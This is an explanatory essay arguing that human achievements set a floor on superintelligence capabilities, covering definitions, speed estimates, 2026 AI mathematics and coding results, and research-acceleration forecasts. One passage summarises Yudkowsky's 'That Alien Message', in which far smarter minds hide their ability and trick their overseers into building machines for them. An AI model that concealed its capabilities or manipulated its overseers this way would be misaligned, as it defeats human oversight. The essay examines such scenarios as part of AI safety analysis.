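# Lower Bounds on What a Superintelligence Could Do, Argued from What Humans Can Do

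## What it means to set a lower bound on a superintelligence

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every kind of thinking that matters. Researchers disagree about whether anybody will build one. People who study the idea want to know what such a mind could do, because that affects how much good or harm it might bring. They have none to observe, and it is hard to guess the methods of a mind far cleverer than one's own.

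One way to estimate what a superintelligence could do is to start with what humans have done. Humans have eradicated smallpox and landed on the Moon. A mind that thinks at least as well as the people who did these things should be able to do at least as much, provided it can get the same tools. If these premises hold, human achievement is a lower bound, or floor, on what the system could achieve. An upper bound, or ceiling, would be something the system could not achieve by any strategy. The floor may be far below what a superintelligence could really do, but it is useful because it rests mostly on history and ordinary science, with little guesswork about alien minds.

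### What counts as a superintelligence

The usual starting point is a definition by the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes the passage for that prediction, as most writers do, but the lower-bound argument requires only the definition.

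The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its current name and wording. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creative work in science. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes a shorter version from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

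Good wrote "all", but Bostrom wrote "practically every" and then "virtually all", which leaves room for exceptions that he did not list. A mind could meet Bostrom's definition and still be worse than people at something, possibly something that a particular human achievement required.

A lower bound also depends on who the machine has to beat. Good compared it with "any man" and Bostrom, in 1998, with the best human brains. Both meant individuals, but most large achievements came from organisations. Bostrom refused to count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences because, he argued, they do much worse than a single brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation. But they do far better than a single brain at eradicating a disease. A machine might outthink every living epidemiologist individually and still do less work in a year than ten thousand of them together.

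Bostrom's 2014 book partly closes that gap by distinguishing three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what "a typical human mind can do, but much faster" (Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*, quoting Bostrom). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains (Leo and Pablo, *Collective superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter. Sotala explains quality through Bostrom's comparison with animals, which cannot reach human abilities even after intense training by human instructors.

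*Superintelligence 5*, the notes for a 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book, distinguishes the direct reach of the three forms of superintelligence from their indirect reach. The forms differ in direct reach, meaning the tasks each is good at from the start, but they have the same indirect reach, since each could eventually build the others. The notes also suggest that a fast mind can do whatever a comparable crowd can do, except supply the crowd's varied knowledge and approaches. Because digital minds can be copied, one machine that matched a single epidemiologist could become ten thousand, given enough hardware. The hardware is an extra assumption, and anyone who wants to include an organisation's achievement in the lower bound has to state it openly. Speed alone may not be enough to match the best human work, because Bostrom's speed superintelligence is a *typical* mind running fast, and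 nobody knows whether a thousand years of typical thought would produce general relativity.

### The argument, step by step

Let X stand for some achievement, such as ridding the world of smallpox. The argument then runs:

1. Humans can do X, given a certain amount of time, a certain number of people and certain tools.
2. The system can do whatever thinking those humans do on the way to X, at least as well as they do it.
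3. The system has, or can obtain, whatever X takes besides thinking.
4. So the system can do X, in no more time than the humans need.

The conclusion's claim about time follows only if "at least as well" in premise 2 covers speed and the system gets its equipment and helpers as early as the humans got theirs. A machine that spends five years acquiring a laboratory that a university already owns will finish late, however well it thinks. There is also a limit to how much time very fast thinking can save, because most projects contain bottlenecks, steps such as a clinical trial that faster or better thinking does not shorten.

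Premise 2 requires less than the word "superintelligence" suggests. The system only has to match people at the thinking that goes into X. A human-level system, one that can do the thinking skilled humans do about as well as they can, would satisfy the premise. A superintelligence is more capable than that, but the argument doesn't rely on the extra ability.

The word "can" is also ambiguous. If a hundred teams try something and one succeeds, humans can do it in the sense that it is possible, but they cannot do it reliably. The conclusion uses "can" in the same sense as premise 1, so a lower bound based on one lucky success shows only that a superintelligence might succeed, not that it would succeed reliably.

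### How anyone knows that humans can do it

The best evidence for premise 1 is that people have already done the task, so no forecast is needed. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox in 1967. The last naturally caught case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the organisation declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Records of the campaign cover the freeze-dried vaccine, the forked needle that stretched the supply, and the practice of finding each outbreak and vaccinating everyone around it. For each of these, a critic can ask whether a machine could do the thinking or get the equipment.

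The resulting lower bound is well supported but narrow. Smallpox had no animal host, it caused a rash that anyone could recognise, and one dose of vaccine protected for years. Polio spreads mostly through people who show no symptoms, and the campaign to eradicate it, which began in 1988, has run for decades without finishing. The eradication of smallpox therefore does not show that humans can eradicate polio, let alone malaria. Moving from "humans eradicated smallpox" to "humans can eradicate diseases" goes beyond the historical record and makes a forecast.

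Forecasts are a weaker support, though sometimes a good one. Suppose specialists expect to have a drug that halts Alzheimer's disease in thirty years. They may have sound reasons, such as progress against other diseases, continued funding and improving instruments. They may also be wrong, and perhaps no single drug can halt the disease. The forecast also includes instruments and discoveries that other people will have supplied by then, so premise 3 has to cover tools that do not exist yet. By itself, the argument shows only that the system could also have the drug within thirty years. A stronger conclusion requires a further claim about how much sooner a faster mind would finish.

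Sometimes the evidence comes from nature. A living cell copies itself and builds intricate molecular machinery from written instructions, in warm water, out of common ingredients. It is an existence proof, a working example that shows something is physically possible. The engineer Eric Drexler relies on it in what he calls exploratory engineering, the analysis of designs that known science permits but present tools cannot build. A natural example is as good as a human precedent for showing that physics allows X, and better than any forecast. But premise 1 is about what humans can do, and the cell is a product of evolution, which took billions of years and occurred across a whole planet.

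In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly points out that inventors took their inspiration from flapping wings but ended up with propellers bolted to a wide fixed wing, a way of flying unknown in biology. Birds had shown that heavy bodies could fly, but people needed a different design to do it.

Bostrom argues that since blind evolution has produced human-level general intelligence at least once, an evolutionary process designed and guided by an intelligent programmer should produce it far more efficiently (quoted in *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*, organism.earth). This assumes that foresight makes up for the enormous scale of evolution's search. It did for flight, but each new case needs its own argument.

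A human precedent is the strongest support for premise 1. Next is a forecast where researchers can describe how to reach the goal and mainly lack time, followed by an example from nature alone. A forecast with no known route to the goal may deserve less trust than the natural example, which at least proves that the goal is physically possible.

### One method is enough for a floor

Floors are easier to prove than ceilings, and the reason is logical. Write M for the set of all strategies open to the system, and v(m) for how good a result strategy m brings on some scale, say the number of lives saved. Let V be the best result that any strategy in M can bring. A single known strategy, m₀, proves that

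V ≥ v(m₀).

To prove that V can be no higher than some ceiling u, one must show that

v(m) ≤ u for every m in M,

and M includes the strategies that nobody has thought of. The floor is a claim that some method works, and one example establishes it. The ceiling is a claim that every method fails.

A new strategy can raise a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do but cannot reduce it, whereas it might disprove an unproven upper bound. Centuries of failed attempts at a task show only that the methods people tried do not work, at least when those people used them, so human failure does not set an upper bound.

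Claimed limits on what machines can do have a poor record. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, recalls prominent computer scientists who declared that no machine would ever invent logical proofs or beat a top-ranked professional at Go. Machines have since done both. Fox concludes that "no machine will ever do X" is naive or unimaginative for almost any X. This evidence doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because people remember the predictions that failed spectacularly and don't keep track of those that have held so far.

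He accepts two upper limits, that no machine will transcend the laws of physics and that none will compute a function that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot compute. His reason for both is that any machine is a physical object, and as far as physicists can tell today, physical processes compute nothing that a Turing machine could not. If that is right, no strategy can exceed these limits, including strategies nobody knows yet. Reasons that general are hard to find in a rich domain, which is a field of action too large and too poorly understood for people to search its best strategies or rule outcomes out.

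The lack of a known upper limit on what a superintelligence could do does not establish a lower bound, though writers on the subject sometimes confuse the two. *Superintelligence FAQ*, a popular introduction from 2016 that draws on Bostrom's book, has an example of each. It explicitly treats Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, as a "lower-bound" on what a superintelligent programmer could do with an internet connection. This is a lower bound because a human did it. The same text imagines a pattern of buzzes and hums that would hypnotise any listener. It admits that the idea sounds silly, but adds that nuclear weapons would have sounded silly to lions. The comparison is a fair reason not to rule the sound out, but no person or natural process has ever produced one, so it cannot be part of the lower bound.

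### Kelly's objection to a single scale of intelligence

Premise 2 is that the system can match the thinking that people put into X. Kelly doubts that any one machine will ever do this for everything people do. Artificial minds will surpass humans in many dimensions, he writes, "but no one entity will do all we do better". He argues that intelligence has no single dimension for ranking minds. Nobody can put a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus in order of intelligence, and a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can. Each mind is strong in some abilities and weak in others, and Kelly expects minds to follow the same engineering rule as everything else, that a device that does everything will be outperformed by devices that do one thing. Two centuries of industry have produced machines that are faster and stronger than people,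 but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

If he is right, lower bounds are hard to establish, because large projects require many different abilities. Eradicating smallpox took virology, logistics, bargaining with ministers, and an understanding of why a particular village was hiding its sick. A system that was superb at the science but hopeless with the villagers would have failed, because the virus would have survived in the villages and spread again.

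The standard reply is that a superintelligence is broad by definition. Bostrom listed social skills alongside scientific creativity, so a machine without social skills is not a superintelligence, and Kelly is talking about something else. This is logically correct, but it means the argument applies to a machine only once someone has shown that the machine is broad enough. Kelly can accept every step and still say that no such machine will ever exist. And when an actual system outdoes people at mathematics and programming, they can't conclude from the definition that it could also run a vaccination campaign. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* says that Bostrom's book has too little to say about the nature of intelligence, and calls this the biggest problem with his argument. The criticism applies to the floor argument here, because the definition requires breadth without explaining which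 abilities come together and why.

Premise 2 is about particular abilities, and a high score on a general measure of intelligence does not guarantee any particular one. Sotala reports such a measure from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who drew on some seventy earlier definitions and defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their formal version, an agent receives an observation and a reward after each action, and its score is the reward it earns across the whole space of environments, weighted in a particular way. This produces the single scale that Kelly says is missing, but the scale comes from the weights, and two agents with the same score may lack quite different abilities.

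A simpler reply accepts Kelly's claim that intelligence has many dimensions and still keeps the lower bounds. We can set the definition aside, list the kinds of thinking that X took, and check whether the system has each one. This sets lower bounds one achievement at a time, so a missing ability removes only the achievements that depended on it from the argument. Kelly's rule about trade-offs does little to weaken this version, because the system only has to match people on the listed abilities, even if specialised machines beat it on every one. His doubts about how far intelligence extends don't weaken it at all, because even if humans are already at the maximum, as he wonders, a machine at the same maximum would still reach every lower bound set by human achievements.

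The abilities don't have to be in one machine, either. Kelly expects people to build complex "societies of mind" out of different modes of thinking, which sounds much like Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence. But Kelly's comparison with industry suggests that specialised minds might still need people to do the work they can't. Although factory machines as a class surpassed human muscle long ago, for most of the time since, workers have carried things between them and handled whatever the machines could not. If specialised minds need the same help, the achievement would belong to the people and machines together.

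Some evidence of how broad real systems can be has appeared since Kelly wrote. An editor's note to *Superintelligence FAQ* mentions that GPT-4, a 2023 language model that later models have far surpassed, could write computer programs and poetry and play chess. This counts against the strong form of Kelly's view, that artificial minds would stay narrow, but it does not show that one system could have every ability on the list for smallpox.

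### Hands, money, trust and legal standing

The smallpox campaign used more than thinking. Vaccinators walked from house to house with needles. The Soviet Union and the United States both donated vaccine during the Cold War. Governments admitted foreign doctors because an organisation of states had sent them, and in some places officials had the authority to vaccinate people who resisted. Premise 3 has to cover all of this. A program has no hands and generally cannot sign a contract or own a warehouse in its own name, and a frightened parent may not open the door to someone sent by a program.

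Kelly would add experiments to the list. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. He writes that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that the slow metabolism of cells limits how fast much of biology can proceed. This is a strong objection to lower bounds based on forecasts, such as a future Alzheimer's drug, because someone still has to run the experiments. It is much weaker against lower bounds based on precedent, because people have already run those experiments and published the results.

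Premise 3 is more secure if institutions cooperate with the system. If the World Health Organization itself used the system to plan a campaign, it would provide the staff, money and legal standing, and the premise would be nearly as secure as it was in 1967. The lower bound would then apply to the system and the organisation together. A system acting alone, or against the wishes of the people around it, would first have to acquire the means, and it might meet resistance that the human campaign never met. Premise 3 therefore depends on the tacit assumption that the world would cooperate with the system about as much as it did with the people who set the precedent. That might be true of a public health campaign, but it plainly would not be true of many other achievements.

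Nakamoto's case is relevant because it appears to show a human starting with almost no resources. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes someone who could only make one post to an internet forum and turned it into a fortune of billions. Nobody needed to meet Nakamoto or know a legal name, so the case is good evidence that a disembodied mind could make money. But this account makes the case look stronger than it is. Nakamoto also wrote working software and spent about two years improving it with volunteers, and many people had to decide, over several years, that the currency was worth something. It is also one success picked out afterwards from an unknown number of attempts, so it shows what a human can do on a good day rather than reliably. The coins that researchers attribute to Nakamoto sat unspent for more than a decade, so the case doesn't show how far wealth acquired without a legal identity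 would go in hiring people and winning trust.

### Motive, probability and date

The argument's conclusion is about ability. A system that could eradicate a disease might not have that goal, or its operators might never ask it to. Bostrom made the same reservation in 1998 about studies of what is physically feasible, which he said can at best show what will happen if people want it to happen.

Nor does the argument come with a probability. A reader can supply one, and the structure of the argument then gives a floor for that as well. Conditional on the system existing, the chance that it can do X is at least the chance that all three premises hold together, which is

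P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2).

Multiplying invented figures of 90, 70 and 50 per cent, for example, gives a lower bound of a little under a third on the chance that the system could do X. The true chance may be higher, because the system might reach X by a route that no human used. Estimating the chance that it *will* do X also requires figures for whether anyone builds the system and what it or its operators want.

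Bostrom added that even if something is feasible and demand for it is certain, that does not determine when it will happen. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). Nobody did, but writers on superintelligence still start from his definition.

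## A human-level mind run ten thousand times faster

A superintelligence could at least do what people can do, as fast as they do it. Electronic switches work millions of times faster than nerve cells, so a machine whose ideas were no better than ours might still have them much sooner. How much sooner depends on how fast a human-level mind could run on a computer and how much of a project consists of thinking.

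### Switches and neurons

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, put the possible speed-up at ten thousand. The figure appears in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It rests on three numbers. A transistor, the electronic switch in a computer chip, can flip a billion times a second. The fastest neurons, on their count, fire a hundred times a second. A machine might need a thousand flips in a row to do the work of one firing. So

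1,000,000,000 / (100 × 1,000) = 10,000.

At that rate a year of thought takes about 53 minutes, and a century takes less than four days. These figures account only for the difference in thinking speed. A machine that never slept would also work 168 hours a week, compared with a person's forty or so, which is a further factor of about four.

The simplest digital brain would treat each neuron as either on or off and use fixed circuitry to produce the next pattern. It would run at the speed of its transistors, but it probably couldn't do a brain's work, because real spikes vary in strength and shape, and it couldn't learn, because its rules would never change. The supplement therefore assumes that hundreds of transistors record each neuron's state and that they flip a thousand times for every spike, with each flip depending on the one before. The supplement considers this far more than a spike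 needs.

A neuron combines signals from thousands of others before it spikes. The thousand flips do not include that step, and nobody has proved how long it takes. The supplement acknowledges that scientists have no agreed figure, but says it would be surprising if the step took well over a thousand flips in a row, since biological computation happens mostly in parallel. That is a reasoned guess, which nobody has checked by running a human mind on a chip. The figure for how fast neurons fire also looks low. Some cells in the cortex fire several hundred times a second, and at 500 a second the same calculation gives a speed-up of 2,000.

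Running a human-level mind ten thousand times faster also requires enough computing capacity. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) reports estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. The faster mind would need 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰, which is ten to a hundred times what the first exascale supercomputer achieved in 2022. The largest AI data centres can already reach that rate with less precise arithmetic. However, some researchers put the brain's capacity far higher, and if they are right, even those data centres would not have enough.

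The estimate combines two existence proofs, since matter already does human-level thinking in brains and switches already flip a billion times a second in chips. The claim that one machine could do both is still a forecast, though a fairly plausible one.

### How much of a project is thinking

Suppose a project takes people ten years, and they spend 95 per cent of that time thinking. A mind ten thousand times faster would finish the thinking in a little over eight hours. It would still have to wait six months for cultures to grow and parts to arrive, so the whole project would go about twenty times faster.

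In general, let p be the share of the work that is thinking and s the speed-up of the thinking. If the original project takes one unit of time, the new one takes 1 − p for everything else plus p/s for the thinking, so

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the point in 1967 about programs that benefit only partly from extra processors. Some values of the total speed-up:

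| Share that is thinking (p) | s = 100 | s = 1,000 | s = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 91 | 99 |
| 0.9999 | 99 | 909 | 5,000 |

The total speedup never exceeds 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes. For most projects, then, the accuracy of the ten thousand figure hardly matters. If the missing step in the neuron estimate makes that figure ten times too high, a project that is 95 per cent thinking still goes almost twenty times faster. The exact value of s matters only when everything besides thinking takes much less than one per cent of the time.

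To the fast mind, a laboratory test that takes a day seems to last 27 years. Hutter considers an agent whose thoughts speed up while its surroundings do not. It receives less information per thought but can reflect longer on each piece, so he expects its decisions to improve. He also suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information.

The formula assumes that the fast mind goes through the same steps as people did. It might find a better way. With 27 years to think before tomorrow's result, it could design its experiments more carefully and need fewer of them. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, contrasts an AI with a pile of uranium bricks. When somebody slides in a rod that absorbs neutrons, the bricks do not try to push it out, whereas an intelligent agent looks for a way round whatever is slowing it down. The formula therefore gives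 a lower bound on the speed-up, the one that comes from doing the project the human way. But some bottlenecks offer no way round, such as a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years. (Economists' models of total research effort also count how many minds are at work, which this formula ignores.)

### Mathematics in 2026

In mathematics, p is close to 1 because a proof doesn't require laboratory experiments. The mathematical work of the AI systems of 2026 tests which steps still take time once the thinking is fast, although these systems are not superintelligences.

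In February, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their AI models solve ten research-level questions (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model, but its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warns that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a central conjecture about the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported ten more results on long-standing open problems, and by September Anthropic and Google had reported advances of their own, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

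On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result used as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. If each group answers about one problem, the model can do such work but succeeds only sometimes, since it produced something OpenAI thought worth publishing on fewer than one problem in ten.

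OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated the argument in one paper and affected two related ones. The company also corrected proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations in 14 others. The withdrawal rate is low, but it covers only errors found in the first day or so. Nobody yet knows the error rate among papers that no expert has read closely, and outsiders cannot rerun the work because OpenAI has released neither the model nor its prompts.

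Experts usually take months or years to accept a major result. Suppose a human mathematician would take two years to prove a theorem and referees would take six months to check the proof. If only the mathematician's work speeds up, which is 80% of the total time, an accepted result arrives at most five times sooner, because refereeing still takes six months.

Machines can take over some of the checking. OpenAI supplied many of its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. In September it had claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint reports that finding the solution took 88 hours and that writing it in formal language and verifying it took 17. If the claim stands, formalizing and verifying the proof took about a sixth of the total time. Lean can't check whether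 the formal statement is the one mathematicians had in mind, or whether the result is important, so people still have to read the papers. But they no longer need to follow every line to know that the steps are valid.

### The port of Bun

Programmers have a similar advantage, because they can run a program and see whether it works. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes in detail a large job done this way. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun and makes the Claude models. In May 2026 he used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun from the language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had kept causing crashes. The job took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at the peak, and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that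 three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

If he is right about the year, the port went about 33 times faster. Hardly any of the eleven days went on writing. At their fastest, the copies of Claude produced about 1,300 lines a minute, and at that rate the whole original would take seven hours. None of that first draft worked, and most of the remaining time went on fixing some 16,000 compiler errors and then getting the program through a test suite with over a million checks. Some of the tests take more than a minute each. Copies of the model undid one another's work, a single slow search could freeze the disk for minutes, and the machine crashed several times. Even though programming is almost all thinking, finding out whether the code was right took much longer than writing it.

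Sumner had two copies of Claude look for faults in everything a third had written, and he merged the new version only when it passed every test. It still had 19 known regressions, where something that had worked before stopped working, and he has since fixed them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found outside evidence that the port is in use. He searched the installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it contained the names of 563 Rust source files from the port.

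The comparison with a year is Sumner's own estimate, and his employer sells the model. The task also suited a machine because a port translates an existing program, and people had already supplied the design and the tests. With a new program, somebody would first have had to work out what it should do.

### Learning a lot from little data

Mathematics and programming require few facts from the outside world, but most other fields require many. People disagree about how much a fast thinker could work out in those other fields from facts already known.

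Yudkowsky wrote a story about this in 2008, *That Alien Message*, set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night stars begin to brighten or dim, one every second, always by a factor of exactly 256. The changes spell out a binary message of 4,194,304 bits over about seven weeks, then stop for ten years. Almost every able mind on Earth works on the message. They notice that it repeats itself with small changes, that the repeats fit a grid, and that the grid could be a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. More grids follow, one every ten years, and physicists work out how things move in the senders' universe. Millennia later they realise that some of the objects are creatures trying to teach them a word for "rock". The humans hide how clever they are, talk their way onto the senders' internet and trick somebody there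 into mixing the chemicals for the humans' first machines. All this takes half a billion years on Earth but only three days for the senders, who never suspect anything.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his data. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. He means only that the theory would be among the hypotheses it was considering. The film could hardly favor general relativity over Newton's theory, since near the Earth's surface the two differ by about one part in a billion, far less than a webcam can detect.

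He grants that finite data limit what anyone can infer. On average, one bit cannot rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Still, 40 bits are in principle enough to single out one theory from a trillion equally likely ones, and the first grid has over four million bits, although many are redundant. He complains that people who hear there is a bound tend to assume it lies near the amounts they are used to.

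The speed-up in the story, half a billion years in three days, is a factor of about sixty billion, much more than the estimate from neurons would allow. A mind running ten thousand times faster than ours would experience 82 years in those three days. It would have between five and six minutes for each frame from a webcam running at 30 frames a second, while the people in the story have ten years for each frame.

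A story also cannot show that the reasoning would succeed, because the author decides whether it does. One episode in the story somewhat supports the opposing view. After years of work on the first grid, two leading theories remain, and the first 128 bits of the second grid are enough to rule out one of them, which the years of thinking had failed to do.

Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes this dependence on data the centre of a case against Bostrom's account of runaway self-improvement. He models a thinker that makes predictions by Bayes' rule,

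P(H|D) = P(D|H) P(H) / P(D),

which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after the thinker has seen data D. It could improve by calculating more accurately, but only until the calculation is perfect. It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. A better prior, meaning a better value for P(H) before any data arrive, would also help, but without data it has no intelligent way to choose one. That leaves better data, and to get those it has to interact with the world. Benthall concludes that a system that only rewrites its own code will run out of ways to predict better. He also warns that with data from a biased sample, flawless reasoning can make predictions worse. He does not regard his argument as decisive against an intelligence explosion.

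Benthall and Yudkowsky agree that data set a limit but differ over how much it constrains a superintelligence. Benthall does not estimate how far below the limit people are. History has examples on both sides. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, and Einstein was the first to explain the drift, in 1915. A faster thinker might have saved most of those 56 years. The Higgs boson supports Kelly's point about colliders. Theorists proposed it in 1964, and physicists confirmed it only in 2012, after building a collider 27 kilometres around. A lower bound can at least assume that the fast mind starts with everything people have published, including results they have not yet understood.

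### Better brains

Bostrom distinguishes quality of thought from speed, and Hutter points out that humans are more intelligent than dogs without thinking faster. Yudkowsky argues that quality could matter a great deal, because small differences between brains have had large effects.

As one example, Yudkowsky told the science journalist John Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that our ancestors did not need exponentially larger brains than chimpanzees to become human. Human brains are about three times as large, and only humans build telescopes. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he adds that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, a comparison he calls incredibly oversimplified. This evidence is limited because people 20,000 years ago had much the same brains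 as ours but no telescopes. Part of the gap comes from language and from knowledge that built up over generations, and it is hard to say how large a part.

His second example, John von Neumann, avoids that problem. Von Neumann did major work in quantum theory, game theory and computing with the same libraries as his colleagues and a head of ordinary size. He is a single case, remembered because he succeeded, and others might have reached many of his results a few years later. Still, he shows that a brain of human size and materials can work at that level, so a fast human-level mind need not be limited to average ability.

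Yudkowsky also cites chess, against the claim that human designers could not push an AI much beyond human ability. He argues that returns on better chess hardware and software did not fall off at about the level of the best players, as they should have if the claim were true. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and programs kept improving. This is good evidence that human ability is not a natural stopping point, at least in chess. But a chess program knows the rules exactly and can play itself millions of times, so it never has to wait for data.

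The last piece of evidence comes from population genetics. A mutation that brings almost no advantage will not spread through a whole species, so the changes that made our ancestors cleverer must have been useful when they spread. This is evidence against the idea that brains had already reached a point where further improvements stopped being useful. It is weaker evidence about scientific ability, because natural selection favored survival and reproduction, and a change that helped somebody form alliances need not have helped with physics.

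Yudkowsky also sets out the opposite case, which he calls an "intelligence fizzle". For many problems in computer science, each further improvement takes exponentially more computing, so results grow only with the logarithm of the effort. If research worked the same way, millions of von Neumanns would achieve only a little more than one would. If a field's results were proportional to the base-10 logarithm of the hours spent on it, for example, raising the effort ten-thousandfold, from a million hours to ten billion, would raise the results only from 6 to 10. But people face the same diminishing returns, so a fast mind would still do in an hour what takes them a year, even if it didn't get very far beyond them.

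### Are humans already universal learners?

Some people accept that a machine could think faster than humans but doubt that it could think in ways humans cannot. They see humans as universal learners. No amount of teaching will give a chimpanzee algebra, but a person with enough time, paper and computers can work through any idea, and only a short life and a small working memory stop us in practice. They compare this with computers. Once a machine can run any program, a larger one can run the same programs faster but cannot run a new kind. They argue that humans have crossed the same line, so no later mind could understand things that are beyond us in the way algebra is beyond chimpanzees.

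The comparison with computers proves less than it seems to. Very simple devices can run any program if they have enough memory, and perhaps an ant's nervous system could too, so this sort of universality can't be what makes people good at algebra. A person could carry out the steps of a calculation by hand for a century without understanding it or knowing whether it was worth doing. It is also unclear which humans count as universal. Few people would invent quantum mechanics even if they never aged and had a computer. If people differ in their ability to learn, there is no obvious reason for the scale to end with the cleverest person. Notes help with an idea too large to hold in the head, but looking things up is slow, and some ideas may make sense only to someone who can see all the parts at once.

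This disagreement matters less for a lower bound than it might seem, because even people who believe in universal learners accept that a superintelligence could have more time and memory than any person. A mind running ten thousand times faster than a human's could do three centuries of thinking in about eleven days.

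## A century of research done in a decade

The speed estimates were about one mind, or a few dozen copies of it, working on a single project. A company with enough hardware could make as many copies of a digital researcher as there are human researchers, about ten million. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that once AI systems can do the thinking of human researchers, the world will more likely than not go through a century of technological progress in ten years or less.

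The estimate that AI could do a century of research in a decade can be read as a lower bound if the human achievement is whatever people would discover over the next hundred years without help from AI. Nobody has made those discoveries yet, so the argument starts from a forecast.

### The last century at ten times the speed

MacAskill and Moorhouse list what people produced between 1925 and 2025. The science includes quantum theory, the structure of DNA and the theory of computation. The inventions include penicillin, the contraceptive pill, jet aircraft, the atomic bomb, high-yield crops and the internet. The list also covers political changes such as decolonisation. They then imagine all of it happening in the decade after 1925. The first astronauts would walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and about 200 days would pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic test. The Cuban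 missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

They expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up most, and fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development, to speed up less. Their "century of progress" is an average, and they calculate it for the whole economy using total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. They take its normal growth to be 1.25% a year, which multiplies it by about three and a half over a century. Much of their list, cosmology for instance, hardly affects that number.

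### How fast machine research effort could grow

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, it would take to contribute as much. In early 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year as developers added chips. Together, these trends would let the population of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, even if each one got no smarter. The number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year. Since 25-fold growth is an increase of 2,400%, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI research effort as growing 600 times faster than human research effort.

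The calculation starts at parity, the point where AI systems together contribute as much research thinking as all human researchers, and covers the following decade in two scenarios. In the conservative scenario, developers can no longer enlarge their training runs, but better algorithms bring a 2.5-fold gain each year and the computing power for running models doubles each year. AI research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. In the aggressive scenario, AI systems also speed up the improvement of their own software, and effort keeps growing 25-fold a year, or about a hundred-trillion-fold over the decade.

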